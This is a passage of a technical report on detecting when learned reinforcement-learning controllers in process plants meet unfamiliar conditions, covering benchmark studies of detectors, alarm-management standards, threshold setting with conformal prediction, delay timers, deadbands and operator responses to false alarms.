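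### Eight detectors on a simulated lander

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) made a broader comparison in *OOD-RL-Bench*, testing eight detectors against nine disturbances in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight measurements and four possible engine commands. They fitted each detector to 30 normal runs and tested it on 20 runs per disturbance. Runs lasted up to 500 steps, and the disturbance began at step 166.

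Four of the disturbances acted on the live simulation. In one, an engine command stuck, and in the other three, the lander's movements grew larger than the policy was prepared for. The remaining five changed only the recording of a completed flight, for example by adding noise or replacing each reading with an older one. The policy had correct readings during those flights, so detecting these changes shows that a detector can flag odd data, but not that it can detect a controller in trouble.

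The benchmark corrects for an error that had probably inflated earlier results. Some scores rise during all flights, even normal ones, so comparing late steps with early ones can look like successful detection. To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues took undisturbed flights and labelled everything after step 166 as abnormal. A detector based on how quickly similar trajectories diverge scored an AUROC of 0.812, although nothing had gone wrong.

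They therefore compared each disturbed step with the same step of an undisturbed flight with the same random seed. With this "matched-time" comparison, the divergence detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, and PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874. The table gives averages over the nine disturbances. The middle column is the false-positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of disturbed steps, and the delay is at most 334 steps.

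| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM (forecast error) | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics over recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Trajectory divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
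| Cumulative sum of deviations | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM ranked disturbed steps best but was the slowest to warn. Its score is

z = min ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ‖²,

where s_{t+1} is the state that actually followed and the minimum runs over many forecasts ŝ sampled from all the networks. One close forecast is enough to keep the score low. The researchers also set its alarm threshold at the highest score seen on separate normal data, which the disturbed scores rarely exceeded.

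The gap between PEDM and ensemble disagreement also matters for a plant. Both use several networks, but only PEDM compares the forecast with the outcome, so only it can detect an error that all the networks share.

The easiest disturbances to detect were noise, missing readings, shuffled readings and a sudden shift in all the measurements. All four changed only the recording, and the best detector for each had an AUROC of at least 0.997. A stuck engine command, which was a live fault, was harder to detect. The kernel density estimate had the best AUROC for it, 0.919, but to catch 95% of the disturbed steps it would also have had to warn on 51% of normal ones, because the lowest-scoring disturbed steps looked like ordinary flight. Mittag and colleagues point out that the estimate responded to the unusual states the lander reached after the fault, not to the fault itself.

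The size of a fault affected detection as much as its type. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when a fault made the lander's movements 15% larger than normal, and 0.927 when it made them 120% larger. A published score for "a change in dynamics" is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the change.

### Fifteen detectors and stricter controls

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) extended their comparison to six simulated environments and fifteen detectors. They also introduced a new detector, ACTI, based on an idea from physics. A large forecast error can mean that something is wrong or just that this part of the process is hard to predict. If the process is equally hard to predict backwards, subtracting one error from the other might leave only the abnormal part.

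ACTI therefore trains two networks on normal runs. One predicts the next state from the present state and action, and the other works back from the next state to the present one. The raw signal is

i_t = log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t),

where q_f and q_r are the likelihoods that the forward and backward networks assign to what happened. The detector then subtracts the average value of i_t at the same step of normal runs, divides by the standard deviation at that step, ignores the sign and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

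The study's controls make its results more credible than most. As in the earlier benchmark, each disturbed run had a matching undisturbed run. Before testing any detector, the researchers chose disturbance sizes by measuring how much they changed the data, so they could not favour sizes that suited their own method. They excluded the 15 of 54 combinations of environment and disturbance that failed this check. They trained ten policies per environment and treated each policy, with its own set of detectors, as one observation. They also built a version of ACTI with only the forward network, to test whether the backward network helped.

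The main results cover the four disturbances that passed the check in all six environments: noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings, and a stuck actuator. The table gives averages for some of the detectors.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22% | 13 |
| Forecast error of one network | 0.911 | 24% | 12 |
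| Statistics over recent steps | 0.898 | 22% | 39 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 35% | 27 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 39% | 53 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 61% | 47 |

ACTI ranked first, but not because of its backward network. The forward-only version had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC, a slightly better AUPRC and a delay about two steps shorter, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it over their original design. Averaging over recent steps raised AUROC by 0.040, and comparing with the same step of normal runs raised it by 0.009. Giving the networks the policy's action as an input added 0.010. In an early pilot with one policy and no undisturbed twins, this last gain had appeared to be about 0.09.

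The ranking supports checking forecasts against outcomes, since even a single network's prediction error detected trouble better than an ensemble's disagreement. The researchers also tested a distance measure that includes the action as well as the state, which might catch an unusual setpoint in a familiar plant state. It averaged 0.862, better than the state-only Mahalanobis distance, but it did worse on LunarLander, and adding it to ACTI brought no improvement. The action may not explain all of its advantage over the state-only distance, because it also used ACTI's averaging.

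PEDM's delay fell from 272 steps in the first benchmark to 13 in this one, but the two used different disturbances, environments and thresholds. The later study set the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, so nearly every detector warned on about 5% of normal steps. On the column, with one score a minute, that would be about 72 minutes of false warnings a day.

The low threshold also makes short delays less impressive. A detector that warned at random on 5% of steps would give its first warning after about 20 steps on average, whether or not anything was wrong. In practice, false warnings tend to cluster, so the wait for one is often longer, but a delay of 11 or 13 steps is probably still partly due to chance.

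Three of the four disturbances in the table again changed only the recording. The harder disturbances are mostly reported separately, for the environments where they passed the size check. With a gradual change in dynamics, ACTI's AUROC was 0.72 on LunarLander and 0.81 on a simplified version of the game Breakout. With delayed readings, it was about 0.68 on both.

### Testing the controller before it runs

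The detectors described so far all compare live data with normal data. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, instead test the controller before it goes into service. Their method searches a simulator for the boundary between conditions in which the controller performs acceptably and conditions in which it fails.

The researchers used two simulated processes. The first is a proprietary model of a papermaking line with 18 sensors and 3 actuators, and they checked it against production data. The line has to keep the paper's weight per unit area within 2% of target and its moisture within 1.5%. The second is the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that control engineers have used as a test problem since 1993. It has 52 measurements, 12 adjustable variables and 21 standard disturbances. Each papermaking run lasts eight simulated hours, and each Tennessee Eastman run lasts 48.

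For a policy π under conditions x, such as a given amount of sensor noise, delay and drift, the method computes

f_π(x) = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3c + 0.2r).

Here v is the rate of constraint violations, c measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, and r is the recovery time as a share of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. If v is 0.1, c is 0.2 and r is 0.25, the score is 0.84, so the policy passes although its violation rate is 10%. The people running the plant have to decide whether that is acceptable, and choosing the weights in the score is part of that decision.

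Simulations take time, so the method chooses them carefully. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks the next conditions by maximising

−|μ(x) − 0.8| + βσ(x) + γw(x),

where μ(x) is the estimated score and σ(x) the uncertainty of that estimate. The first term favours conditions near the boundary and the second those the model knows little about. In the third, w(x) is larger for conditions the plant is likely to meet, according to a written specification that Jang and colleagues call the deployment contract. The constants β and γ set the balance.

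Another network then uses a summary of the search to estimate the policy's risk, and the method adds a safety margin based on that network's errors for 500 other policies. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the conditions drawn from the contract. The method either deploys the policy, rejects it or abstains, in which case the plant keeps its fallback controller.

The main comparison is between DEPLOY-RL and an ensemble gate, which also decides before deployment whether to accept a policy. On average over the two processes, 4.4% of the policies that DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the ensemble gate. DEPLOY-RL also gave a definite answer for more policies, 89% compared with 80%. When the researchers adjusted both methods to give definite answers for 85% of policies, the unsafe shares were 4.8% and 8.2%. The unsafe share for an existing boundary-search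 method was 7.2%. That method used 185 simulations, compared with 152 for DEPLOY-RL and 320 for the ensemble gate.

These results favour searching for failures over relying on disagreement, but Jang and colleagues don't explain how their ensemble gate turns disagreement into a decision, so a better gate might narrow the difference. Much of DEPLOY-RL's advantage also comes from its option to abstain. Without that option, 16.4% of the approved policies were unsafe. The formal guarantee is looser than the measured results. It allows up to a 10% chance of approving an unsafe policy, and it holds only for the simulator and the conditions in the contract. When the actual conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 19.4%. Recalibrating as conditions changed reduced it to 9.2%.

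### Where the controller works and where its data lie

A performance map and a map of the training data can classify the same state differently. On the column, T² rejects the lighter feedstock and accepts the fouled trays. A performance map would mark the lighter feedstock as acceptable if the policy happens to write the right reflux setpoint there, and it could mark the fouled trays as a failure if it includes deposits among its conditions. The performance map gives more useful information, but it requires a simulator that is accurate in conditions the plant may never have experienced.

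The performance map is also difficult to use during operation, because someone has to know where on it the plant is. The column has no sensor for deposits on its trays, so an operator could not tell whether the plant had crossed that boundary. Jang and colleagues say that operation outside the contract should trigger abstention or recalibration, but this requires a live detector to identify when the plant has left the contract. Engineers could use the map to decide which departures deserve a warning and one of the live signals to detect them.

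### What transfers to a real plant

These tests differ most from a plant in how fast conditions change. The gradual disturbance in the LunarLander benchmark reached full strength in 200 steps, which would be a little over three hours at one step a minute. If deposits build up on the column's trays over three months, the change per minute is about 650 times smaller. Even in the benchmark, PEDM had the best AUROC for gradual drift, 0.869, but its average delay was 326 of the 334 remaining steps, so it almost never warned in time. The detector using statistics over recent steps warned after 81 steps, with an AUROC of 0.799.

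A simulator also provides normal data that researchers know to be free of faults, whereas a plant historian's records contain faults that nobody noticed. Researchers can rerun a simulation without the disturbance for comparison, but engineers can't do this with a real plant. The closest substitute is probably a comparison with periods of similar feed, load and weather.

Part of ACTI's design has the same problem. Its calibration uses the number of steps since the start of the run, which makes sense for a spacecraft landing and perhaps for a batch reactor or a start-up, but not for a distillation column that runs for two years. Using one calibration for all steps lengthened ACTI's delay by about 16 steps in the tests, so it would probably perform worse on a continuous process than its main results suggest. The averaging over recent steps should transfer more easily.

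Most of the tests also measure whether a detector responds to a shift, regardless of whether the shift does harm. The 2021 benchmark came closer to measuring harm by keeping only the changes that made the policy fail, but it therefore could not show how often a detector would warn about harmless changes. The NAMAC and LADDR tests did count errors, but in a predicted fuel temperature and not in a controller's actions. DEPLOY-RL measures harm to the process, but only before the controller goes into service.

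Researchers could test the warnings more directly in a simulator. At each warning, and at a sample of moments without one, they could copy the simulated plant's state and run it forward twice, once with the learned controller and once with the fallback. A warning would count as correct if the fallback did better by enough to outweigh the disruption from switching. None of these five studies ran this test, although it matches the decision an operator faces.

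The figures in all five studies come from simulations, and none of the studies records false and missed warnings at a working plant. To compile such a record, staff would have to log the outcome of every warning and also look for periods when the controller performed badly but the detector gave no warning. The second task is harder because nothing prompts anyone to investigate, but without it the plant cannot estimate how often the detector misses trouble.

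## Turning a score into a warning without creating nuisance alarms

At the thresholds used in the fifteen-detector tests, one controller would give the column's operator more than an hour of false warnings a day. The operator also watches a whole section of the plant, so engineers have to decide which high scores to show and in what form. Process plants already have standards for deciding this for other signals.

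### What counts as an alarm

ISA-18.2, the American standard on alarm management from the International Society of Automation, defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal of an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a response" (quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management*, 2010). The international standard, IEC 62682, specifies "a timely response", according to ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021). EEMUA 191, a widely used guide from an association of industrial equipment users, leaves the response out of its definition but calls for every alarm to have a defined response.

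Siemens also lists the targets in ISA-18.2. An average of 150 alarms a day for each operator position, or about one every ten minutes, is very likely to be acceptable. The most an operator can manage is an average of 300 a day, or about two every ten minutes. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains these targets by the time an operator needs to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process respond, which is about ten minutes.

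Average alarm rates don't show bursts, so there is also a criterion for alarm floods. A flood starts when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target is to keep floods to less than 1% of the time, or about seven hours a month.

ISA-18.2 also sets targets of no chattering or fleeting alarms and fewer than five stale ones. A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly in a short time, a fleeting alarm appears briefly without repeating, and a stale alarm stays on for more than about 24 hours.

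These numbers come from editions published between 2009 and 2016. The international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), is now in its second edition, and EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024), is in its fourth, so a plant should check its targets against the current texts. The new EEMUA guide has separate sections on alerts, events and prompts, which resemble alarms but have a different purpose.

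According to ABB, plants have so many alarms because adding one has become easy. Until the 1970s, each alarm took up space on a panel and someone had to justify it. In a modern control system, adding one takes a few clicks, and plants often use alarms for ordinary notifications. An OOD warning would be just as easy to add.

### When an out-of-distribution signal qualifies

To screen a proposed alarm, Siemens suggests asking whether it indicates an abnormal condition, whether it requires the operator to act, and whether other alarms indicate the same condition. These questions are general, so applying them to an OOD signal takes some judgement.

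The column's lighter feedstock gives readings of 58 tonnes an hour and 112 °C. This combination is abnormal, but no other alarm detects it because both readings are within their usual ranges. The signal can be an alarm only if the plant has written down how the operator should respond, because a high score alone doesn't tell the operator what to do. A reasonable response would be to compare the thermometer with its neighbours on the column, phone the upstream unit, and hold the reflux at its last setpoint until the unit replies.

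The same questions give different answers for the column's other conditions:

| Condition | Form of the signal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter feedstock, closed loop | Alarm | The controller may already be writing a bad setpoint, and no other alarm detects the condition. |
| Lighter feedstock, advisory operation | Status indication beside the recommendation | The reflux does not change until the operator enters the new setpoint. |
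| Feed rate of 66 tonnes an hour | No separate alarm | The high-feed alarm already covers it. |
| Feed rate of 50 tonnes an hour, after repair of the vibrating pump | Status indication | The network probably interpolates well enough, and the operator has nothing to correct. |
| Forecast errors that grow over several weeks | Entry in the engineers' log | The likely response is to plan a cleaning of the trays, which nobody does within minutes. |

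For each alarm that passes the screening, engineers record the cause, the consequence, the recommended response and the time available. The cause and consequence are hard to fill in for an alarm based on an OOD score. The lighter feedstock and the drifted thermometer both give a T² of 123, so the recommended response has to begin with diagnosing the cause.

The consequence helps to set the alarm's priority. A simulation of an electricity network suggests that giving higher scores higher priority can go wrong. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent to run generators, batteries and other equipment on a local grid. An ensemble of neural networks predicted the agent's future reward, a measure of operating cost and constraint violations, and the OOD score was how much their predictions differed. Zhang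 compared this score with four density and distance measures computed from the policy network's internal features.

All five scores separated unfamiliar episodes from normal ones about equally well. The AUROC was 0.967 to 0.977 for the density and distance measures and, depending on ensemble size, 0.971 to 0.986 for disagreement. But disagreement ranked episodes by harm much better than the other four did. The rank correlation between the score and the agent's lost reward was 0.61 for disagreement and between −0.22 and −0.16 for the others. For extra constraint violations, it was 0.46 for disagreement and at most 0.11 for the others.

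Disagreement probably did better because the networks were predicting consequences. The density and distance scores did not rise in proportion to the severity of the consequences. The result comes from one simulated network, but until a plant has its own evidence, engineers should base a warning's priority on what could happen to the process, not on the size of the score.

Whether an alarm is relevant also depends on the plant's operating state. Siemens describes suppressing irrelevant alarms, such as a low-flow alarm after the pump has tripped. An OOD alarm is irrelevant when the learned controller is off. During start-up, for example, the column is far from the controller's training data, but the operator has nothing to take over because the controller is off.

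Major upsets are harder to deal with. A failing distillation column can set off tens to hundreds of alarms, and most upsets also take the plant outside the controller's training data, so the OOD alarm would go off along with the rest. It is worth including only if it requires an action from the operator that the other alarms do not, such as switching off the learned controller.

An OOD condition can also last a long time. If the column processes the lighter feedstock for a week, an alarm that stays on throughout becomes stale after the first day. Operators can shelve it, but that hides it only for a set period. A better design would sound the alarm when the column enters the condition and replace it with a status indication once the operator has responded.

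### A threshold based on normal operation

Engineers often set the threshold at a quantile of the scores from normal operation, such as the value that 99% of them fall below. The limit of 9.2 on the column's T² is also a 99% quantile, but it is calculated by assuming that the readings follow a bell curve. Taking the quantile from recorded scores avoids that assumption. The scores should come from data that the networks did not train on, because training data make the threshold too low, as in the NAMAC tests.

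Conformal prediction is a version of this method with a guarantee. Engineers compute the scores of N normal examples, called the calibration set, and sort them from smallest to largest. For a target false-positive rate δ, the threshold is the score at position

K = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 calibration scores and a 1% target, K is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score.

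This follows from counting. If a new normal score is added to the 999 and nothing distinguishes it from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This holds for any scoring method, however badly it measures familiarity, so we can't infer from it how often the detector will catch real trouble.

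The calibration set has to be large enough for the target. With 99 scores and a 1% target, the threshold is the largest score in the set. With 98 scores, K is still 99, but the set has no 99th score to use as the threshold, so the detector could never warn.

The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have drawn. The false-positive rate for the set they did draw follows a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − K and K. With 999 scores, it will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

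*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) used this method to decide when a simulated self-driving car should stop relying on its neural networks. Ten small networks predicted a pedestrian's next position, and the score was the variance of their predictions in the direction where they differed most. With 100 calibration scores and the threshold set at the 97th lowest, the target false-positive rate was about 4%. (The paper's theorem gives the same Beta parameters for the share of normal scores below the threshold, but they belong to the share above it.)

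When the score was below the threshold, the car planned around the predicted path. When the score was above it, the car assumed that the pedestrian could move in any direction at up to 4.5 metres a second. In half the simulations, the pedestrian crossed normally. In the other half, the pedestrian did so for 1.3 seconds and then ran at the car.

The detector gave a false warning in 12 of 270 checks (4.4%) during normal crossings and a correct warning in 210 of 230 checks (91.3%) after the pedestrian began to run. All 20 misses came in the first two checks after the change, so they delayed the warning but did not prevent it. The car never hit the pedestrian. In normal crossings, it got past the pedestrian in 60% of runs, compared with 70% for a version that always relied on the networks, a difference of about one run.

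### Why plant data break the guarantee

The counting argument holds only if the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. Plant data violate this assumption in several ways.

Data from neighbouring minutes are alike. If the column's engineers calibrated on 999 consecutive minutes, the set would cover less than 17 hours, perhaps a single night with a steady feed. Nearly all of the next day's scores could be higher than the calibration scores.

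Contreras and colleagues faced the same problem, because a pedestrian's successive positions are closely related. They took one random point from each of 100 recorded trajectories for calibration and trained the networks on the rest. The column's engineers could take one minute from each of 999 days, which is nearly every day in their three years of data. But the minutes on either side of each calibration minute would still be in the training data, so the networks would have learned from almost identical records and would agree too closely on the calibration minutes. The pedestrian study has the same weakness, although its false-positive rate was still close to the target.

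Keeping whole days out of training would be safer. If the engineers set aside 199 days and take one minute from each, the threshold for a 1% target is the 198th smallest score. This is a fairer test of how the threshold will perform on new days, but it is less precise because, with so few scores, the actual false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to nearly 3%.

However the calibration data is sampled, future conditions may differ from it. If the calibration days come mostly from winter, the scores will rise in summer because the condenser's cooling water is warmer, even if the controller still performs well. Recalibrating every month would bring the false-positive rate back down but, like daily retraining, could hide gradual fouling.

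Unnoticed faults in the calibration set have a similar effect. In a set of 999 scores, nine lie above the threshold. If those nine came from minutes when an unrecorded fault was present, the threshold would be the highest normal score. The detector would then warn less often than intended, in both normal and abnormal operation.

Even a correct rate for each check is a poor guide to the rate over a longer period. In another test, Contreras and colleagues applied their method to recorded street traffic, again with a target of about 4% for each point. They counted a pedestrian's trajectory as abnormal if any point in it exceeded the threshold. The detector caught 91.7% of the trajectories in which they had altered the pedestrian's behaviour, but it also flagged 869 of 6,230 normal ones, or 13.9%.

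That is more than three times the rate for a single point, but much lower than it would be if the points were independent. A pedestrian visible for a full 20-second scene appeared in 41 points. If each point had an independent 4% chance of a false warning, 81% of those trajectories would have contained at least one. Many pedestrians were visible for less time, but the gap is large enough to suggest that false warnings clustered in a few trajectories. In a plant, clustering strongly affects how many alarms the operator receives.

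### A threshold based on missed trouble

Engineers can instead set the threshold according to the share of bad situations they are willing to miss, as Zhang did for the electricity network. He ran the learned controller from a set of held-out states and compared its long-run reward and constraint violations with those of a reference policy. He counted states as critical if the learned controller did much worse in them. For a tolerated miss rate of 10%, he set the threshold so that 10% of the critical states scored below it. During operation, a conventional optimizer took over whenever the score was at or above the threshold.

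With a 10% tolerance, the optimizer took over in 75.8% of held-out episodes. This removed 94.0% of the excess constraint violations and 90.7% of the lost reward in the critical states. With a 20% tolerance, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and still removed 88.0% of the excess violations. Many of these takeovers may have been justified, so the takeover rates are not false-alarm rates, but they show how often a system may have to intervene when its designers limit only the misses.

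Frequent switching to a fallback is tolerable when a computer does it automatically and the fallback performs well, but it would be much less tolerable if each switch required an operator. Suppose the column's engineers find 50 bad states in a simulator and accept missing five of them, so they set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 scores. If 15% of normal minutes also score that high, the detector will give false warnings for 216 minutes a day.

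With a single threshold, engineers can choose the false-positive rate or the miss rate, but not both. The other rate depends on how much the scores from normal operation overlap with the scores from abnormal operation. Plotting both groups of scores first would show whether any threshold is acceptable.

Zhang's method is useful because it measures harm to the process, but it needs examples of the controller failing, which a plant can usually get only from a simulator. It also needs a reference policy good enough to show what the controller should have achieved. The miss rate holds only for the kinds of trouble in the calibration set. Zhang calibrated on artificial changes in demand, solar output and price, and a failed sensor might produce quite different scores.

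### Delay timers

If the column's detector achieves its 1% false-positive rate and produces one score a minute, the score will exceed the threshold an average of 14.4 times a day in normal operation. If every exceedance sounded an alarm, this one signal would use nearly a tenth of the operator's 150 alarms a day, and ten such controllers would use almost all of them.

A delay timer, or on-delay, delays the alarm until several scores in a row have exceeded the threshold. If the scores were independent from minute to minute, three false exceedances in a row would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, and the average wait for such a run would be about 1.9 years.

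But false exceedances cluster. Suppose that after one false exceedance, the score has a 70% chance of being above the threshold in the next minute too, while the overall rate stays at 1%. The 14.4 exceedances a day then come in about 4.3 runs, each lasting 3.3 minutes on average. About half of these runs reach three minutes, so the operator receives about two false alarms a day instead of one in two years. To reduce this to about one a month, the timer would have to wait for 15 exceedances in a row.

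Engineers should test a timer on the recorded scores in their original order, because multiplying probabilities gives a figure that is far too optimistic.

Timers also delay correct alarms. Suppose that during a real excursion, the score exceeds the threshold in 60% of minutes, independently. Without a timer, the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.6, or 1.7 minutes. For n exceedances in a row, each with probability q, the average wait is

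(1 − qⁿ) / (qⁿ(1 − q)),

which comes to 9.1 minutes when n is 3 and q is 0.6. Every score below the threshold resets the count. If the operator has only 15 minutes to take over, the timer has used more than half of them.

The long delay applies to borderline conditions. The lighter feedstock has a T² of 123 against a limit of 9.2, so nearly every minute's value would exceed the limit, and a three-minute timer would delay the warning by only two minutes.

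A compromise is to require three exceedances in any five minutes. If each minute again has an independent 60% chance of an exceedance, the alarm takes 5.5 minutes on average. In normal operation, false alarms would occur about once every four months if the minutes were independent, and more often if exceedances clustered.

*Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, Izadi and Chen, 2011) derives general formulas for these delays. It models the alarm as a system that moves between a few states, such as "no alarm", "one exceedance so far" and "alarm". The model also includes an off-delay, which clears the alarm only after several readings in a row have fallen below the threshold. The formulas count an alarm on the first abnormal reading as zero delay, so the waits of 1.7 and 9.1 minutes become 0.7 and 8.1. Like the simple formula, they assume that successive readings are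 independent.

In their worked example, normal readings average 0 and faulty ones average 2. The threshold is 0.67, where the share of normal time with a false alarm equals the share of faulty time without an alarm. The on-delay and off-delay are equal. The last column is a recalculation.

| Readings in a row | False and missed alarm rates | Published average delay (readings) | Recalculated delay |
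|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.26% | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 13.76% | 1.26 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 6.37% | 2.89 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 2.63% | 5.04 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 1.01% | 7.66 | 11.4 |

The published delays do not match the published error rates. With no timer and a 25.26% chance that a faulty reading falls below the threshold, the paper's formula gives a delay of 0.2526/0.7474, or 0.34 readings, not the published 0.21. The paper appears to use 2 as the variance of the faulty readings when calculating delays, but as their standard deviation when calculating error rates. The recalculated column uses 2 as the standard deviation throughout.

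The difference affects the paper's design example, which limits false alarms to 4%, missed alarms to 3% and the average delay to six readings. Adnan and colleagues choose a timer of four readings because its published delay is 5.04. With a delay of 7.1, it would fail the requirements, and so would every other timer in the table. Their design procedure is still sound. It finds the shortest timer that meets the error limits and the longest that meets the delay limit, then relaxes the requirements if the first is longer than the second.

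### Deadbands

During an excursion, a score that hovers around the threshold can make the alarm chatter. If the score is above the threshold in 60% of minutes, and each minute is independent of the others, an alarm without a timer would start about 14 times an hour. That is more than the maximum manageable rate for all of an operator's alarms combined.

A deadband prevents most of this by using separate limits for raising and clearing the alarm. Suppose the alarm starts at the same threshold but clears only when the score falls below a lower limit, which happens in 5% of minutes during the excursion. The alarm then starts about three times an hour. An off-delay would further reduce the number of alarms.

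A deadband does little to reduce the number of isolated false alarms in normal operation, because it doesn't change the limit that triggers them. It also keeps each alarm on for longer. A noisy score may need both a timer to deal with brief exceedances and a deadband to deal with repeated ones.

Siemens reproduces the starting alarm deadbands and delays that the 2009 edition of ISA-18.2 gave for ordinary measurements. For flow, the deadband is 5% of the instrument's range and the delay is 15 seconds. For temperature, they are 1% and 60 seconds. Siemens also cites an industry study in which delays, together with other configuration changes, reduced operators' alarm load by 45% to 90%.

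These values do not apply directly to an OOD score. Unlike a thermometer's range, the range of T² has no upper limit, so 5% of it has no meaning. Engineers could instead raise the alarm at the 99% quantile of normal scores and clear it at the 90% quantile. The delay would also be longer than the standard's values, because three readings take three minutes when the score arrives once a minute.

### How many warnings would be correct

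Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly wrong warnings if trouble is rare. Suppose the column runs for 10,000 hours, a little over a year, and its controller is in trouble for 20 of them. The detector flags 90% of the bad hours and 2% of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Controller in trouble (20 hours) | 18 | 2 |
| Controller working well (9,980 hours) | 200 | 9,780 |

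Of the 218 flagged hours, 18 are correct, or about 8%. This share is the warning's positive predictive value. In general, it is

dr / (dr + f(1 − r)),

where d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and r the share of time in trouble.

Even if the detector caught all 20 bad hours, the share of correct warnings would rise only to 9%. For half the warnings to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.18%. Test results can therefore mislead. About half of LADDR's rejections were correct, but errors were over a hundred times more common in its test than trouble is on the column.

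The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how the hours group into alarms. Suppose the 20 bad hours come from two long episodes, and the 200 false ones are scattered singly through the year. The operator then receives two correct alarms and 200 wrong ones, so 1% are correct. That will probably affect how seriously the operator takes the next alarm. If the false hours instead come in runs of ten, there are 20 wrong alarms and 9% are correct.

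Engineers can raise the share of warnings that are correct by issuing them only when trouble is more likely. Suppose 15 of the column's 20 bad hours fall within the 200 hours that follow changes of feedstock. If the error rates stay the same, the detector correctly flags 13.5 of those hours and wrongly flags 3.7, so 78% of the flagged hours are correct. But a change of feedstock can make harmless states look unfamiliar. If the false-positive rate in those hours is 20% instead of 2%, the share of correct warnings drops to 27%, which is still higher than the share for the whole year.

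The drawback is that no alarm would sound for the other five bad hours. A high score at those times could still appear as a status indication, and an engineer could review the log the next day.

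## How operators respond to warnings that are often wrong

If 8% of the column's flagged hours are correct, its operator will soon have seen many false warnings. Psychologists have studied how people treat such warnings, mostly in laboratory experiments with students. None of the experiments described here used an OOD warning, but several simulated a chemical plant's control room.

### Compliance and reliance

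Compliance with a warning system means acting when a warning sounds, and reliance means refraining from action while the system is silent. The psychologist Joachim Meyer drew this distinction in papers of 2001 and 2004, and argued that false alarms mainly damage compliance while misses mainly damage reliance. An operator who has answered many false alarms expects the next one to be false too. Discovering a miss makes an operator stop trusting the silence and spend more time watching the raw readings, which leaves less time for other work.

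Compliance should therefore depend on the positive predictive value (PPV), and reliance should depend on the *negative predictive value* (NPV), the share of silent periods in which nothing is wrong. For the column, the NPV is 9,780 out of 9,782 silent hours, or 99.98%. This is weak evidence that the detector works, because the controller works well in 99.8% of all hours anyway.

People comply less with alarms after many false ones, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, summarise two experiments on it from 1995. Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were correct but slowly when only 25% were. Bliss and colleagues found that the share of alarms that most people answered roughly followed the share that were correct, which is called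 probability matching. About 10% of participants answered all the alarms or none.

Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are correct and a person answers 30% of them at random, the decision is right 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 70% of the time. But a plant cares about costs as well as the number of right decisions. Responding is worthwhile if

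pL > (1 − p)C,

where p is the PPV, L the loss that a response to a correct warning prevents, and C the cost of responding to a false one. When p is 8%, the operator should respond to every warning if L is more than 11.5 times C.

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) tested whether compliance and reliance are independent. They varied the PPV and NPV of alerts and measured response times and how much evidence people required before acting. Compliance did not change with the NPV, but reliance changed with the PPV, so false alarms also affected what people did when there was no alert. People's ratings of their own confidence showed no such cross-effect. Manzey and colleagues saw no clear sign of it either, although they had not designed their experiments to look for it. If the effect is real, reducing false alarms would improve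 both compliance and reliance.

### Alarms that nobody can check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments at the Technical University of Berlin in which 256 students supervised a simulated chemical plant. About six containers of product a minute passed a control station, where an automatic system showed a green light or sounded an alarm for bad quality. Participants had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, they calculated and ordered supplies of chemicals. They lost the same number of points for missing a fault as for sending a good container for rework.

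In every condition, the alarm detected 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that were correct, by changing the percentage of containers that were bad, from 5% for a PPV of 10% to 81% for a PPV of 90%. Participants practised with feedback on their errors, then learned the exact figures.

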